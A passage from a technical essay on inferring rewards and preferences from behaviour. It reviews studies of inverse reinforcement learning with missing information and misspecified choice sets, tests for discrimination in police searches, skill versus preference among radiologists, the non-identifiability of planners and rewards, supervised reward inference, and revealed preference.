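A third measure of error is the value the agent would lose if someone acted on the inferred reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies it when an analyst can choose the environments in which to watch an expert. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change the weight or friction of the objects a skilled operator handles. The analyst first cycles through the available environments and then picks the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After $n$ rounds, the largest loss in any of the environments is roughly proportional to $1/n$.

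The main theorems assume that the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus of known weight. If this assumption fails, for example because the analyst has the weight wrong, the results still hold, but with an additional error proportional to the expert's *suboptimality*. More demonstrations reduce the rest of the error but not this additional part.

This resembles the bound of Hong and colleagues more closely if we measure the expert's suboptimality in the same way as the loss, with the entropy bonus included. In a one-step decision with an entropy weight of 1, the suboptimality then equals the average divergence between the expert's policy and the softmax policy for the true reward. For the clinician at clinic A, it is again 0.15 per patient.

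By this measure, confusing the clinician who gains 0.01 from treating with the one who loses 0.01 is a small error. It reverses the order of all policies, but acting on it loses at most 0.02 in reward per patient. However, the measure requires the analyst to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the list of features is wrong, the analyst can still infer the wrong reward from an expert whose behaviour fits the softmax model exactly.

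## What if the agent knew something the analyst did not record?

The clinician in our example errs one time in ten, whatever the severity. Suppose she has a colleague who never errs, but who finds a complication in one patient in ten that reverses the right decision. If nobody writes the complications down, his records look exactly like hers. An analyst will infer the same reward for both, even though only her departures from the usual choice are mistakes.

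Rust's model of bus engine replacement allows for unrecorded information through shocks that only the agent sees, but it assumes these shocks are drawn independently each month. That assumption fails when the information persists, as with a knocking noise, which usually lasts until someone repairs the engine, or an allergy, which lasts for life.

Missing information can reverse the sign of an inferred preference. Suppose a treatment has a value of 1 for 60 per cent of patients with some condition and −5 for the other 40 per cent, who have an allergy that the records omit. A clinician who knows about the allergy and never errs will treat 60 per cent of these patients. Fitting the softmax model to these choices gives treatment a reward $\log 1.5 = 0.41$ higher than no treatment. A computer that had only the records and acted on this reward would treat everyone, at an average loss of 1.4 per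 patient. Skalse and Abate's guarantee that the agent's most frequent action is the best one does not apply here, because the clinician and the analyst see different states.

### The smallest change that makes the agent look optimal

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example. Doctors always give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure, and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure, ordinary IRL infers that B is better and that doctors get a quarter of the decisions wrong. It is equally plausible that the doctors were right and the dataset is incomplete. Benac and colleagues say the choice depends on whether we trust the data collection or the doctors, and they choose to trust the doctors. They then look for the smallest amount of extra information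 that would make the recorded actions look optimal.

Their method has two phases. The first fits an ordinary maximum causal entropy model to the recorded observations $x$, which gives a reward $\bar r(x,a)$ shared by all patients. The second freezes that reward and gives each patient $n$ a personal addition to it:

$$r_n(x,a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \kappa(x,\mu_k)\, z_{n,k,a}.$$

Each $\kappa(x,\mu_k)$ is a smooth bump centred on some point $\mu_k$ in the space of recorded observations, and $z_{n,k,a}$ is how much the bump adds to the reward of action $a$ for this patient. The algorithm chooses these additions to match the patient's recorded treatments, with a penalty on the additions' total absolute size. The average size of the additions per patient measures how much information may be missing.

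Benac and colleagues change the reward, although they describe this as a perturbation of the observations. The size of the change therefore depends on how much noise they assume in the agent's choices, so they fix the noise coefficient at 0.3 in all their experiments to make the sizes comparable.

The method was tested on simulated navigation, a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, and real records of how intensive-care doctors treated low blood pressure. In the navigation tasks, a hidden variable determines whether the agent turns left or right at certain places, and the accuracies in the table are for those places only.

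| Task | Hidden or recorded information | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | With personal additions | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | one turn, one hidden variable | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| | two turns, one hidden variable | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| | two turns, two hidden variables | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy | all but the least useful feature recorded | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
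| | time and two tissue measures recorded | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| | only time recorded | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | all 14 clinical variables and time recorded | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| | time and weak predictors recorded | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| | only time recorded | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The additions vary in size as they should. A second turn doesn't increase the size if the same hidden variable governs both turns, but a second hidden variable more than doubles it. In the intensive-care data, including variables that hardly predict treatment leaves the size almost unchanged, and including useful ones cuts it by more than half. The additions also appear in sensible places. In the chemotherapy simulator with only time recorded, the largest were near months 3, 9 and 22, around which ordinary IRL did badly.

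The rise in accuracy is much less informative, because the algorithm fits 120 adjustable numbers to each intensive-care patient's own treatments, one for each combination of 30 bumps and four possible actions. Benac and colleagues note that with no limit on their size, the additions could encode everything the doctor did.

The output estimates how far the reward must vary between patients for the doctors to look near-optimal. It isn't evidence that they were near-optimal. For the clinician who errs one time in ten, the method would indicate missing information even though her records are complete, and it would indicate more for her colleague who errs one time in five. Random mistakes may even produce a larger figure than a real gap in the records. The penalty applies once per patient, so one addition to the reward can account for an allergy that affects ten decisions, but ten unrelated mistakes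 may need several. The method also indicates missing information if patients see doctors with different values. The figure of 5.63 for the full intensive-care records could therefore come from unrecorded bedside observations, mistakes, disagreements among doctors, or a mixture.

The method also does not repair the shared reward. In the blood-pressure example, the reward still favours treatment B for everyone, because the first phase fitted it without the missing variable. Benac and colleagues propose the size mainly as a warning. A large value is a reason to collect better data or use methods designed for hidden variables, and it does not much matter for that purpose if some of the apparent gap is error.

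### Options the agent did not have

The analyst may also be wrong about what the agent could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she has not noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

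Freedman and colleagues model a robot that assumes the person makes a softmax choice from a list of options. The denominator of the softmax formula covers every option on the list, so the list determines what the person appears to have rejected. If the person picks something that is not on the robot's list, the robot can tell immediately that the list is wrong. Freedman and colleagues therefore study the cases in which the choice is on both the person's list and the robot's, and the robot has no sign of an error.

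They sort these cases by how the two lists overlap and by whether the person had access to the best option on either list. They ran 24 simulations for each kind of error, in which a person demonstrated a route across a grid with patches of lava. *Regret* is the reward a robot loses by learning from the wrong list instead of the right one, so it is negative when the wrong list helps.

| Robot's list | Did the person have the best option? | Robot's confidence | Mean regret |
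|---|---|---|---|
| omits some of the person's options | yes | usually too high | 0.04 |
| adds options the person lacked | yes | usually too low | −0.04 |
| omits some and adds others | yes | usually too high | −0.001 |
| adds options the person lacked | no | usually too low | 0.23 |
| omits some and adds others | no | varies | 2.06 |

The first two rows are mirror images. Freedman and colleagues prove that average regret is zero if the person would choose the same thing from either list and each pair of lists is as likely to occur in one order as in the other. Swapping the lists turns a loss into an equal gain, so the two cancel. The result is not very comforting, since real mistakes are unlikely to be symmetric. Shoppers often overlook packets, and a robot with a catalogue of the shop will nearly always have the longer list.

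The last row contains the most serious errors. Suppose four drugs work equally well and have side effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A doctor who dislikes side effects has only the last two in stock, so she always prescribes the drug with side effects of 3. An analyst who thinks she was choosing among the first three sees her pick the worst drug every time and infers that she likes side effects, more strongly as the data accumulate. If the analyst instead assumed that all four drugs were available, the softmax model (with $\beta = 1$) would fit best with a reward that rises by 0.42 per unit of side effects. She would still appear to like side effects, but only moderately, because she would also appear to have turned down the drug with the most.

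The average regret of 2.06 depends heavily on one simulation, which had the largest regret in that group, 24.7, and accounts for half the average. The median regret was zero for every kind of error. The experiments still show that very bad inferences can happen, and the drug example illustrates why.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a longer list of options, because it makes the worst kind of error less likely. This is reasonable if the person had the best option, but the peanut robot went wrong because its list was too long. A robot in another of their experiments went wrong for the same reason, with a regret of 0.67. The person had considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed she had also rejected a route that avoided the lava altogether. An analyst would do better to find out what was in stock, or ask the shopper what she saw.

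### Reading a tolerance from outcomes

If the records include what happened after each decision, the analyst can work around some of the missing information. For example, a police officer might search a car whenever the chance of finding contraband is at least $t$. This threshold is a tolerance for fruitless searches, and unlike the tolerance parameter for the mice, it has a definite unit. An officer with a threshold of 10 per cent accepts up to nine fruitless searches for each find.

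Comparing how often officers search different groups of drivers will not reveal the threshold, because officers respond to cues that nobody records. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) notes that researchers still use such comparisons in nearly every field that studies discrimination, usually assuming implicitly that they have all the relevant variables. In 1957 the economist Gary Becker proposed comparing success rates instead. If searches of one group find contraband less often, officers are apparently searching that group on weaker grounds. This *outcome test* is attractive because the success of a search depends on everything the officer noticed, recorded or not.

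But the test uses the average chance among the people searched, while the threshold is the lowest chance at which an officer will search someone. Suppose two officers both have a threshold of 10 per cent. In the first officer's town, every driver has either a 1 per cent or a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband. In the second's, the chances are 1 per cent and 50 per cent. Both officers search only the more suspicious drivers, so the first finds contraband in 75 per cent of searches and the second in 50 per cent. Becker's test would indicate that the second officer is more tolerant of fruitless searches, though the two have the same threshold. If the second officer raised his threshold to 40 per cent, he would search the same people and still look more tolerant than the first. We can infer from his searches only that his threshold is above 1 per cent and no higher than 50.

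The percentages come from *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016), which applies them to two groups of drivers. *Infra-marginality* means that most people searched are well past the margin, so the success rate of searches is weak evidence of where the margin is. Lending has the same difficulty because, as *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) explains, a group's repayment rate is an average over borrowers with different levels of risk.

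The same problem arises with smoother distributions of risk. Simoiu and colleagues construct two cases in which officers search 71 per cent of red drivers and find contraband in 39 per cent of those searches, while for blue drivers the figures are 64 and 44 per cent. The threshold for searching red drivers is 30 per cent in both cases, but the threshold for blue drivers is 35 per cent in one and 25 per cent in the other. No one can therefore tell from these rates alone which group faces the lower threshold.

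### What a distributional assumption buys

Simoiu and colleagues' own method, the *threshold test*, estimates the thresholds and the distributions of risk together. The test models the officer's estimate of each driver's chance of carrying contraband as a draw from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with one parameter for the average and one for the spread. In the model, the officer searches if this estimate exceeds the threshold, and finds contraband with probability equal to the estimate.

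Each combination of racial group and police department then has three unknowns, the threshold and the two parameters of the distribution, but only two observed numbers, the search rate and the success rate. With four groups and 100 departments, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations. Simoiu and colleagues reduce the unknowns to 606 by assuming that each parameter of the distribution combines an effect of the group with an effect of the department. For the average risk, this means that the difference between two groups, measured in log-odds, is the same in every department. They also assume that thresholds in different departments are draws from a common distribution, which makes the estimates for small departments more stable.

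They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina.

| Drivers | Search rate | Success rate | Estimated threshold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16) |

The success rates for white and black drivers are close, but the estimated threshold for black drivers is less than half as high. In Raleigh, searches of black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16 against 13 per cent), so the outcome test implies bias against white drivers. The threshold test implies the opposite, with estimated thresholds of 6 per cent for black drivers and 9 per cent for white drivers. Under its model, the higher success rate comes from a larger group of black drivers who were obviously carrying contraband. This explanation has some independent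 support, because stops of black drivers were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search based on seeing suspected contraband.

The differences persisted through several checks. Simoiu and colleagues simulated officers whose thresholds vary from stop to stop, analysed the data separately by year, time of day, age and gender, and confirmed that the test finds little "discrimination" between days of the week. When they counted only searches based on probable cause, the thresholds rose to 40 per cent for white drivers and 8 per cent for black drivers. The gap remained, but the thresholds evidently depend a lot on which searches the analyst counts.

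None of these checks can confirm the assumption about risk. If the difference in risk between two groups varies from one department to another, that variation will tend to show up as a difference in the estimated thresholds. The estimates also assume that officers judge risk correctly. If an officer applied a 14 per cent threshold to everyone but thought black drivers twice as risky as they are, his estimated threshold for them would be 7 per cent. He would still be treating them unfairly, but because he misjudged their risk rather than because he applied a lower threshold to them. Simoiu and colleagues add that officers may apply a lower threshold when they suspect a more serious offence, and the data do not record the suspected offence.

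### Skill that looks like tolerance

The towns in the example had different drivers. Suppose instead that every decision-maker gets the same mix of cases. Their decisions may still differ because some read the cases better than others.

Researchers have often ruled this out by assumption. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, for example, attributes differences in doctors' use of scans to their patients' needs and the doctors' own tendency to test. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, allowed both skill and preferences to vary. They studied 4.7 million chest X-rays that 3,199 radiologists read for emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Patients generally went to whichever radiologist was on call, so assignment was close to random within a given hospital and time of day.

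For each radiologist, Chan and colleagues estimated a *diagnosis rate*, the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia, and a *miss rate*, the share who had pneumonia but were sent away without a diagnosis. They counted a miss when a patient came back and received the diagnosis within ten days. The diagnosis rate rose from 8.9 per cent at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 12.3 per cent at the 90th, and the miss rate rose from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent.

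If radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in their tolerance for missed cases, those who diagnosed pneumonia in more patients would miss fewer cases. Ten extra diagnoses would prevent between zero and ten misses. Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, so skill must vary. The pattern was even stronger in the 44 hospital stations where patients' ages gave no sign of non-random assignment. A standard analysis that ignored skill would imply that diagnosing pneumonia, and so prescribing antibiotics, makes patients more likely to return with untreated pneumonia.

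To separate skill from preference, they assumed that each patient has an underlying degree of illness and that the radiologist sees a noisy signal of it. Skill is the correlation between the signal and the illness. Preference is a weight $\beta_{\text{miss}}$, the number of unnecessary diagnoses that are as bad as one missed case. A radiologist who knows her own skill should diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability exceeds $1/(1+\beta_{\text{miss}})$.

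They estimated an average weight of 6.71, which means diagnosing pneumonia once its probability reaches 13 per cent, and an average skill of 0.85. Skill ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. The table applies their model to two radiologists with skills of 0.76 and 0.93 and the same weight of 6.71, using their estimate that 5.1 per cent of patients have pneumonia. The last two rows give the weights an analyst would infer by assuming that both radiologists have average skill.

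| | Skill 0.76 | Skill 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis rate | 11.8% | 9.5% |
| Miss rate | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Weight inferred from diagnosis rate | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Weight inferred from miss rate | 3.8 | 14 |

The less skilled radiologist gives missed cases the same weight as her colleague does, but she is less sure about each patient. She therefore diagnoses pneumonia in more patients to be safe, and still misses more cases. An analyst will conclude from her diagnoses that she is unusually worried about missing pneumonia, or from her misses that she is unusually relaxed about it.

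After allowing for differences in skill, Chan and colleagues estimated that the weight ranges from 5.60 at the 10th percentile to 7.91 at the 90th. If everyone had average skill, the variation in diagnosis rates would fall by 39 per cent and the variation in miss rates by 78 per cent. Giving everyone the average weight would cut the variation in diagnosis rates by 29 per cent and have no significant effect on misses.

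Random assignment does not produce these numbers by itself. It allows the comparison of miss rates and diagnosis rates, which is enough to reject equal skill and, if radiologists can be ranked by skill at all, to say which of some pairs is better. The exact figures depend on the assumption that illness and signal follow a joint normal distribution. For a given skill, that distribution determines a curve of all the combinations of correct and false diagnoses that a radiologist could reach by moving her threshold. Her actual combination lies on only one such curve, which gives her skill. The slope of the curve at that point is the rate at which she could trade false diagnoses for correct ones, and it gives her weight:

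$$\beta_{\text{miss}} = \frac{1-S}{S \times \text{slope}},$$

where $S$ is the share of patients with pneumonia.

The data give one point on a radiologist's curve, her rates of correct and false diagnosis, but not the curve's slope there. In the fitted model, a radiologist of average skill and weight diagnoses 80 per cent of patients with pneumonia and 7.3 per cent of those without. The normal curve through that point has a slope of 2.8, which gives a weight of 6.71. Another standard family of curves sets the rate of correct diagnosis equal to the rate of false diagnosis raised to some power. Its curve through the same point has a slope of 0.92, which gives a weight of 20. Observing the same radiologist at several thresholds, a remedy Chan and colleagues mention, would trace out part of her curve. This could be done, for instance, when the cost of a diagnosis changes but her skill does not.

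Testing the decision-makers to get more information can also do harm. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) finds that if the tester never sees what the rejected decision would have led to, a test can identify the better of two decision-makers only by making their decisions worse.

Chan and colleagues use "preference" to cover both what a radiologist values and anything else that shifts her threshold, such as outside incentives or a false belief about her own skill. They point out that the distinction doesn't matter for measuring the harm done by a badly placed threshold. But it matters to a hospital that wants to change her behaviour, and to anyone who reports the weight as something she values.

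Mistaking skill for preference can lead to bad policy. If radiologists differed only in how much they minded a missed case, a hospital could improve outcomes by giving them all the same diagnostic threshold. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, even the best common threshold left patients slightly worse off, because less skilled radiologists need to be more cautious. Having two radiologists read each X-ray closed about 35 per cent of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis, assuming, optimistically, that their errors are independent.

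## Can the behavioural model be learned together with the reward?

The radiologist study estimated skill and preference together, but it fixed in advance the rule that leads from them to a diagnosis. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without assuming such a rule, an analyst cannot learn both the rule and the reward from records of behaviour, however many there are.

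### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *planner* for an agent's rule $p$ that turns a reward $R$ into a policy $p(R)$. The analyst knows the policy $\pi$ and wants to find the pair $(p, R)$ that produced it. Every pair in the table produces exactly the policy of the clinician who errs one time in ten. That clinician treats 10, 90 and 90 per cent of patients at severities 0, 1 and 4 respectively.

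| Gain from treating at severity 0, 1, 4 | Planner |
|---|---|
| −0.5, 0.5, 3.5 | takes the better action 90% of the time |
| 0.5, −0.5, −3.5 | takes the worse action 90% of the time |
| 0, 0, 0 | treats 10%, 90% and 90% out of habit, whatever the reward |
| −2.20, 2.20, 2.20 | softmax with $\beta = 1$ |
| −2, −1, 2 | takes what seems the better action 90% of the time, but mistakes severity 1 for severity 4 |

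Any reward is compatible with any policy $\pi$, because a planner could return $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. The clinician's habit in the third row is such a planner, so its reward could even be for increasing the hospital's electricity bill.

The second row comes from a different construction. For any planner $p$, define its opposite by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so an agent who pursues the opposite reward with the opposite planner behaves identically.

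This ambiguity is worse than potential shaping because it affects the whole reward, and observing the agent in more environments does not reduce it. If the analyst can assume that the agent chooses by softmax, observing it in a second environment can identify the reward up to a constant. But without that assumption, a clinician who wants the opposite of what ours wants, and who usually chooses wrongly, will behave the same way as ours in every hospital.

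Someone who acts for an agent without knowing its reward therefore risks a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy there is some reward under which the policy loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice could. Suppose treatment is worth either 1 or −1, and withholding it is worth 0. A computer that picks the wrong action loses 1. One that tosses a coin loses 0.5 on average in both cases, and no other rule has a smaller worst-case loss.

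### Why simplicity does not choose

Scientists usually choose among competing explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object. The clinician's habit and the reversed clinician both score well on this measure, although they look contrived.

Take any pair that fits the policy, including the simplest one. A short extra program can run the planner on the reward to get $\pi$, declare $\pi$ to be a habit, and attach a reward of zero. So the habit explanation is at most a few bits longer than any rival:

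$$K(\text{habit } \pi,\, 0) \le K(p, R) + c.$$

The constant $c$ is small in any reasonable programming language. Reversing a pair adds just as little length, since it takes two minus signs. Counting running time as well as length makes no difference. Requiring a simple reward doesn't help either, because no reward is simpler than zero. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out explaining all behaviour as habit, but not a model that treats some decisions as habits and others as perfectly rational.

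Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is much more complex than the contrived ones, and they give examples to support this. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's irrationality would have to include the size of every such effect. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and people sometimes disagree with their own earlier answers, so choosing one account requires information that the policy does not contain.

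I would not put much weight on the conjecture.

The shortest program for the clinician's habits may well compute them from something like a weight on side effects and an error rate. The habit explanation would then contain the same computation as the intended one, and the two would be about equally simple. A method that relies on simplicity alone still couldn't choose between them.

The constant $c$ could still matter. A prior that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit would make one explanation about 1,000 times as probable as another that is 10 bits longer. The theorem therefore doesn't show that such a prior gives the clinician and her opposite equal probability. But the difference in length depends on the programming language, and the right explanation isn't guaranteed to be the shorter one.

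### What the result leaves open

The result rules out any method that uses only behaviour, allows every planner and otherwise relies on simplicity, but a method that restricts the planner can still work, even if the restriction is weak. If the analyst assumes that the clinician takes the better action more than half the time at every severity, only the first and fourth explanations in the table remain, and all three signs are the same in both.

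Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and cannot be deduced from observation alone. They point out that people judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions.

Information about how the agent decides can help too. In one of their examples, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and infer from his confident play that he has the better hand. These two rewards are opposites, and calling is rational given her beliefs in each case. If Alice were a program, we might find out which reward she has by reading her code, provided that a variable named "probability of winning" really represented that probability.

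### Separating beliefs from preferences

Alice's case is ambiguous because we don't know her beliefs, a problem economists have studied for decades. The unknowns in a dynamic choice model are the discount factor, the rewards and the agent's beliefs about what each action leads to. Rawat and Rust count 20,101 unknowns in a model with 100 mileage bands and two actions. Of these, 20,000 are beliefs, and the policy provides only 100 numbers from which to infer all the unknowns.

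The usual solution is to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. The analyst can then estimate the beliefs from records of what happened. This is reasonable for Harold Zurcher, who had watched buses break down for 20 years, but not for someone who misjudges how long work takes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. If he did this every term, an analyst who assumed rational expectations would have to conclude that he doesn't much mind missing deadlines.

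One could ask him how long he expected the paper to take. To see what such an answer adds, suppose a bus manager's replacements imply that he counts the risk of a breakdown as a cost of 100 dollars a month. He may think the chance is 1 per cent and the loss 10,000 dollars, or 2 per cent and 5,000 dollars. His choices depend only on the product of the two, so they can't show which he believes. If he says 2 per cent, and this is the belief he acts on, the loss must be 5,000 dollars.

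An event that changes his beliefs but not his preferences can serve the same purpose. Suppose the manufacturer announces that the monthly chance of a breakdown is 3 per cent, he believes it, and the expected cost implied by his replacements rises from 100 to 150 dollars a month. The loss from a breakdown is then $150/0.03 = 5{,}000$ dollars, so his earlier belief was $100/5{,}000$, or 2 per cent. If the analyst knows only that the announcement raised his estimate, she can infer that it rose by half but not what a breakdown costs him. The method also fails if the announcement makes him mind breakdowns more, for instance by mentioning lawsuits.

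When the reward is known, researchers can instead infer the agent's beliefs from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues of professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve. The researchers assume that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they can then infer from the choices how the server thinks each direction affects the chance of winning. A server who was also saving energy for the next game would seem to have mistaken beliefs, because the assumed reward leaves out that goal.

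The discount factor does not always have to be assumed either. According to Rawat and Rust, Abbring and Daljord showed that certain restrictions on the reward are enough to identify the discount factor under rational expectations, and Yao and colleagues showed that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both discount factors and rewards.

An agent's mistaken beliefs can help an analyst infer its reward, if the analyst knows what those beliefs are. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan describe an agent near a hole with two possible rewards to pursue. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the analyst learns nothing about the rewards from its move. An optimistic agent heads for the larger reward despite the risk, so the analyst can tell which one is larger.

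All these methods still assume that the agent tries to get what it wants. Without that assumption, the manager who says 2 per cent might want breakdowns but be very bad at causing them.

### Learning the planner from known rewards

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, which lets an analyst combine evidence from many tasks. This assumption does not exclude the reversed planner, so they also assumed either that the analyst knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

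They tested the idea on simulated agents moving around grids with good and bad squares. Some agents gave in to nearby temptations, some planned only a few steps ahead, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. The planner was a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose layers imitate repeated use of the Bellman equation. With known rewards, the method has two stages:

1. Give the network the maps and rewards of the known tasks, and adjust its weights until it outputs the agents' policies.
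2. Freeze the weights, and for each new map adjust the reward until the network outputs the policy observed there.

Without known rewards, they trained the planner and the rewards together while pulling the planner towards optimality.

In 2019, Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could give more accurate reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss was much larger than the gain, even when some rewards were known. They concluded that for the foreseeable future researchers would need to combine data with what they already know about human biases. Their finding applied to one kind of network and left open whether the data contained enough information for a better method to succeed.

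### Learning the reward directly

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) collect many tasks with known rewards and train a network to predict the reward directly from the behaviour, without a planner. One part of the network condenses the recorded behaviour into a list of numbers. Another predicts a state's reward from that list and the state. Training minimises the squared error over labelled states, which need not be states the agent visited.

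A prediction that minimises squared error is a conditional average. With unlimited data, the method therefore returns

$$\bar R(s, t) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s) \mid T = t\big],$$

where $T$ is the recorded behaviour and the average runs over the training population. The estimand is the mean reward among training cases that behaved in this way.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that the network's predictions converge to this average in every state. They assume that the network can represent the average, training finds the best possible fit, the labelled states cover the whole environment, and new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training data. Because a policy's expected total is linear in the reward, the best policy for the average reward is also the best choice for someone who doesn't know which possible reward is the true one. If the predictions are within $\delta$ of the average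 everywhere, acting on them loses at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.2 when $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that has to reach a point or carry an object to it. In the hardest demonstrations, the arm circled the mirror image of the goal. In others, it gestured towards the goal without touching the object. The researchers then trained a new policy on the inferred reward and measured how close it came to the goal, on a scale where 0 is the starting distance and 1 is the goal.

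| Task and behaviour | 80 tasks, 100 labels each | 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labels each | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, circling the mirror image | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Carry, circling the mirror image | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Carry, gesture only | not reported | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Three standard imitation methods scored zero or below on these tests, as expected, because copying the demonstrations would not complete the task. The larger training set contains 12.8 million reward labels, which are easy to generate in a simulator. Where the labels did not cover regions that a policy might explore, the new policy sometimes exploited errors in the predicted reward. When the network had to predict only the goal's position, 80 tasks were enough to score 0.93 on reaching and 0.76 on carrying, but this requires knowing in advance that only the position matters.

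Schwarzer and colleagues also reran the grid experiments, training on 5,000 policies with known rewards. Their method recovered nearly all the available reward for every type of agent and did at least as well as the learned planner in every condition. The disappointing 2019 results therefore seem to have come largely from the planning network, at least for these simulated agents.

### From a formula to a population

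The supervised method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result because its training data include rewards. If 99 per cent of training cases with some behaviour have reward $R$ and the rest have $-R$, the method returns the average, $0.98R$. If the two were equally common, it would return zero. The analyst therefore needs a training population in which reversed planners are as rare as they are among the agents of interest, but no longer needs a formula to exclude them.

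The clinician example shows how much the estimate can depend on the training population. Suppose all the training clinicians err one time in ten, but half have a true $w$ of 0.2 and the other half 0.9. They behave identically, so the method estimates 0.55 for all of them, which is wrong for each one. If three-quarters had the lower weight, the estimate would be 0.375. Our clinician, whose true $w$ is 0.5, would also be assigned 0.55 or 0.375 depending on the training population, and more records of her decisions would not change the estimate.

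Inference can be less accurate for an agent from outside the population. Suppose nearly all experienced clinicians who treat fewer than half of their severity-1 patients have weights above 1. A trainee with a weight of 0.5 who keeps forgetting to treat these patients will look like one of those clinicians, and so appear to have a weight above 1. Her behaviour may not seem unusual, in which case a check for unfamiliar behaviour would not catch the mistake.

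Replacing the formula with a dataset is an improvement when the analyst can draw training cases from the same population as the agents of interest and knows the rewards in those cases. A company could ask a random sample of its customers to show a robot where to put objects, and use the results to interpret its other customers. The data would reflect all the customers' biases and odd gestures, including those nobody has named. The company could also hold back some of the tasks and measure how often the inferred reward is wrong. An analyst can't test the softmax formula this way on records without known rewards.

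Even then, people may act differently on goals they have been given than on goals of their own. Many of the quantities analysts want also have no labels to train on. An experimenter can set how many lever presses earn a pellet, but not how much a mouse dislikes pressing. A hospital can learn about a clinician's error rate by telling her which outcome to aim for in an exercise, but it does not know how much weight she gives to side effects when she treats real patients.

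## What can be concluded without a model of the agent's errors?

A hospital with no labelled cases and no reason to trust the softmax formula can still learn something from a clinician's records if it assumes less about her mistakes and accepts a less precise answer. Economists have a well-developed method of this kind called *revealed preference*, which treats every choice as a comparison. If a shopper buys one basket of food when she could have afforded another, she presumably likes the first at least as much. The method needs no formula for her utility (the economist's word for reward in one-off choices), but in its basic form it assumes that she makes no mistakes.

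### Purchases that contradict each other

Suppose the shopper buys basket $q^t$ at prices $p^t$ on visit $t$. Write $q^t \,R\, q$ if basket $q$ would have cost her no more than $q^t$ did, and $q^t \,P\, q$ if it would have cost less. If $q^t \,R\, q$, she must like $q^t$ at least as much as $q$. If $q^t \,P\, q$, she must like $q^t$ more, because she could have bought $q$ and spent the change on extra food.

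The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out circles:

$$\text{if } q^{t_1} R\, q^{t_2} R \cdots R\, q^{t_K}, \text{ then not } q^{t_K} P\, q^{t_1}.$$

A shopper who violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) would have to prefer a basket to itself. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the harder converse, that if a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, then some continuous utility function that always rises with quantity makes every purchase the best affordable one. *Afriat's theorem* therefore reduces a question about infinitely many utility functions to a check on a list of prices and quantities.

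In a hypothetical example, four shoppers each spend 24 dollars on each of two visits. On the first visit, rice costs 2 dollars a kilo and beans cost 1. On the second, the prices are reversed.

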